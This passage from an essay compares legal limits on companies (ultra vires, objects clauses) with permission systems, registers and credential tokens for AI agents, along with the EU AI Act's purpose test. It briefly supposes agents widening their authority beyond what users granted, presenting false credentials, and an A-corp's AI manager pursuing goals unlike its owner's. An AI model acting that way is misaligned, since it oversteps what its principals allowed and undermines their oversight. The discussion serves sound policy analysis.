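Permission systems allow this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a standard permission such as "files.read" does not record the purpose of a task, which documents it concerns, who may receive them, or that access should end with the task. Suppose the bakery's owner gives her agent this permission so that it can prepare the March accounts. The agent may also be able to open staff medical notes, and it may still have access in June. The paper calls the general problem "authority drift", in which the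 permission in effect becomes broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the user granted.

Such drift can happen within a single task, whereas companies' implied powers grew over decades through precedent. When the U.S. Supreme Court let a Florida railway run a hotel, other companies could cite the decision. One agent's broad reading of an instruction does not bind other agents, but a supplier could train a model to treat more steps as implied, and every customer would get the change at once. Existing tests compare agents over a short period, so they do not show whether this is happening.

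### When the seller cannot see the limit

The fuel merchant in *Jon Beauforte* lost his money because of an objects clause he had never read. Cases like his helped persuade Parliament to make objects clauses bind directors but rarely outsiders. Limits on AI agents would come under the same pressure if sellers often lost money because of limits they could not reasonably check.

At present they probably would not. The bakery would usually have to pay for its agent's ticket despite the owner's instruction.

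Software could make a stricter rule fairer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a public register of what each agent may do. An entry might allow an agent to deal in only one kind of asset, commit its owner to no more than $10,000, and act only until a certain date. A seller's software would check the agent's digital signature against the register in milliseconds. A purchase outside the agent's limits would fail verification, much as a card payment over the cardholder's limit is declined.

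At a 1-in-500 chance of a problem, a £50 check was worthwhile only for losses above £25,000, but an automated check costing a tenth of a penny would be worthwhile for any loss above 50p. That price is invented, but even at 10p the merchant should check before accepting a £1,000 order. Refusing to enforce a deal outside the agent's limits would then be less harsh, because the merchant could easily have checked those limits. However, a computer can check some limits much more easily than others.

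| Limit on the bakery's agent | Could a seller's software check it? |
|---|---|
| At most $400 for each purchase | Yes |
| No purchases after 1 June | Yes |
| At most $400 a month in total | Only if it can see a running total |
| Only flights | Yes, if sellers label their goods consistently |
| Only what the bakery needs | Not reliably |

The limits on AI agents that are easiest to check resemble the old ceilings on companies' capital more than the limits on companies' purposes. Legislatures repeatedly raised those ceilings, so a limit that is easy to check can still erode.

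Easy checking also doesn't help a pedestrian who is hit by an AI-operated vehicle and never chose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues add that agents may present false credentials, and that some businesses would rather not check because they want the sale or prefer not to know. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to verify them. This would revive something like constructive notice, but with a register that is much easier to consult.

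### Could agents move somewhere more lenient?

Competition would loosen limits on AI agents if users could easily switch to whoever granted broader permissions, and if whoever granted them gained from the switch. This is plausible for software suppliers, because a user who dislikes approval requests can choose another product. Claude Code replaced most of its approval requests with an automated check, but the check was stricter than the human testers, so the change is not good evidence of a race to remove limits.

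*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) applies the argument to states. The law professor Shawn Bayern had shown that anyone could in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company, a flexible American business form. LoPucki warned that it would be "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate companies that algorithms controlled, because governments compete for charters and companies can easily move between jurisdictions. Such companies could choose their regulators, and LoPucki expected the competition to end in no meaningful regulation.

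LoPucki compared eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders when it formed, which American states generally did not, but those members could be other companies. Swiss and Chinese law gave some of a company's human officers real responsibilities. Elsewhere, an algorithm could apparently hire any human representatives the law required and tell them what to do. LoPucki ranked the Cayman Islands the most accommodating and Switzerland the least.

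An algorithm-run company could exploit these differences, as the sugar refiners did when they moved to New Jersey. But LoPucki compared what the law allowed and did not count companies that algorithms actually ran or moved.

A government can also regulate what an agent does in its territory, wherever the agent's owner is incorporated. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act applies to foreign suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU, and to systems whose output people use there. A Cayman charter would not exempt a company whose agent ranked job applicants in Paris, though regulators would still have to find the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's registrations of AI-run companies, subject to minimum standards. This would make a lenient registration less useful abroad.

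### Who would notice?

Few people could enforce a company's purpose, and many of them learned of a breach too late. An agent's limits could erode similarly if nobody with a reason to object saw its permissions grow. The user may be the only person who knows what she originally allowed. Public supervision is difficult too. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise.

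Software reduces the need for enforcers because technical permissions can block an act before it happens. A spending limit on a card works even if nobody is watching, whereas ultra vires took effect only after a company had signed a contract, unless a shareholder got an injunction in time. Refusing a payment also avoids leaving an innocent seller with an unpaid bill.

But software also makes a limit easier to widen. The shareholders of the Ashbury company could not change its objects even by a unanimous vote. The bakery's owner can raise the card limit in seconds without telling anybody. She also has a good reason to, since she bought the agent to handle things she had not foreseen. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* acknowledges that "useful agents need authority that can change".

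If erosion is the main worry, someone should review changes to an agent's permissions as well as its individual actions. A business could require a second person to approve any wider permission and keep a record of the change. English company law similarly requires a three-quarters vote and a filing with the registrar before a company can remove a restriction on its objects.

### Europe's intended-purpose test

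The EU AI Act shows how a limit based on purpose can fail when a product has no particular purpose. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 based duties largely on what each AI system was for. A system for ranking job applicants would face strict rules, but similar software for sorting recipes would not. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the final Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its own documents. The provider therefore writes the purpose that determines its duties, much as founders wrote their company's objects.

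IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the proposal for the Act did not mention general-purpose AI. In 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the EU's Council of ministers, suggested applying most of the Act's requirements to all general-purpose AI. BSA, a software industry group, objected that duties should depend on a tool's intended purpose. Company promoters had wanted broad purposes to gain powers. Software suppliers had a different reason to favour a purpose test, because a tool sold for no particular purpose might avoid the strictest rules.

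The final EU AI Act kept the purpose test for high-risk systems and added separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament proposed these rules, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). The Act's *Recital 97* describes such a model by its ability to perform many different tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Lawmakers thus responded to general-purpose models by regulating capability as well as purpose. When companies' purposes became general, lawmakers relied more on separate laws, such as antitrust law, against particular harms.

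If a provider sells an agent for office work and a recruitment firm uses it to rank applicants, the firm could take on the provider's duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that Article 25 places these duties on anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could make the supplier responsible too. DLA Piper (2026) reads them as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded those uses in all the relevant documents. Excluding them only in the terms of service may not be enough. Essequibo Rubber faced no extra duties for listing many kinds of business in its objects, but a supplier that advertises its agent for everything might face them. It would then have a reason to exclude hiring in its documents and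 to avoid looking closely at how customers use the agent.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a static purpose a "foundational flaw" because agents find new ways to reach a goal. But an agent that finds an unexpected way to get a cheap ticket is still booking travel. The purpose test is harder to apply to an agent that books travel one day and ranks job applicants the next.

Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They did so lawfully, before the duties took effect, and did not repeal them.

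### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the register as part of a plan for an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that let it make the company do anything the law permits. The manager could give other agents tokens with narrower permissions, such as inspecting network settings without changing them or spending up to $100. A bank or seller would check an agent's token before dealing with the agent.

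An A-corp would therefore start with something like Delaware's "any lawful act or activity" clause. Its narrow limits would apply only to the agents below the manager, and the manager would choose those agents. Arbel and colleagues expect it to choose carefully, because an agent with different goals could waste resources that the manager needs. They infer this from incentives, not from experiments. Careful selection also protects the owner only if the manager's goals match hers. Otherwise she would depend mainly on limited liability, which would normally cap her loss at what she had invested.

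The company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that one of its agents had acted ultra vires, because the law would not recognise those agents as separate actors. But a contract without a valid credential would not count as the company's contract. *Rolled Steel* similarly distinguished between acts a company had no power to do and misuse of a power it had, although an A-corp's limits would come from its tokens.

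### Scope in a credential

*Rethinking Access Control* describes other ways to record an agent's authority, including signed credentials that tie authority to a specific request and tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adjust to the risk for high-stakes work. These methods could stop authority from growing as one agent passes work to another, but they would not stop the owner, or an A-corp's manager, from issuing a new, wider token.

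*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on where an agent's authority comes from. It proposes a system called AULA, in which a register ties each agent to an identified legal person. Software would compare the agent's actions, as they happened, with legal instruments such as contracts. Those instruments could also reflect the legislation in force at the time.

Blycha and colleagues argue that technical limits written only by the organisation using an agent may control what the agent can reach but do not establish its legal authority. The bakery's card limit was one such limit. AULA's designers still list empirical validation as an open question.

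An independent register could make erosion visible if it recorded every expansion of an agent's permissions and who approved it. But Essequibo's objects were on a public register too, and that did not keep them narrow. A register for agents would have the same weakness if it accepted whatever scope their owners filed.
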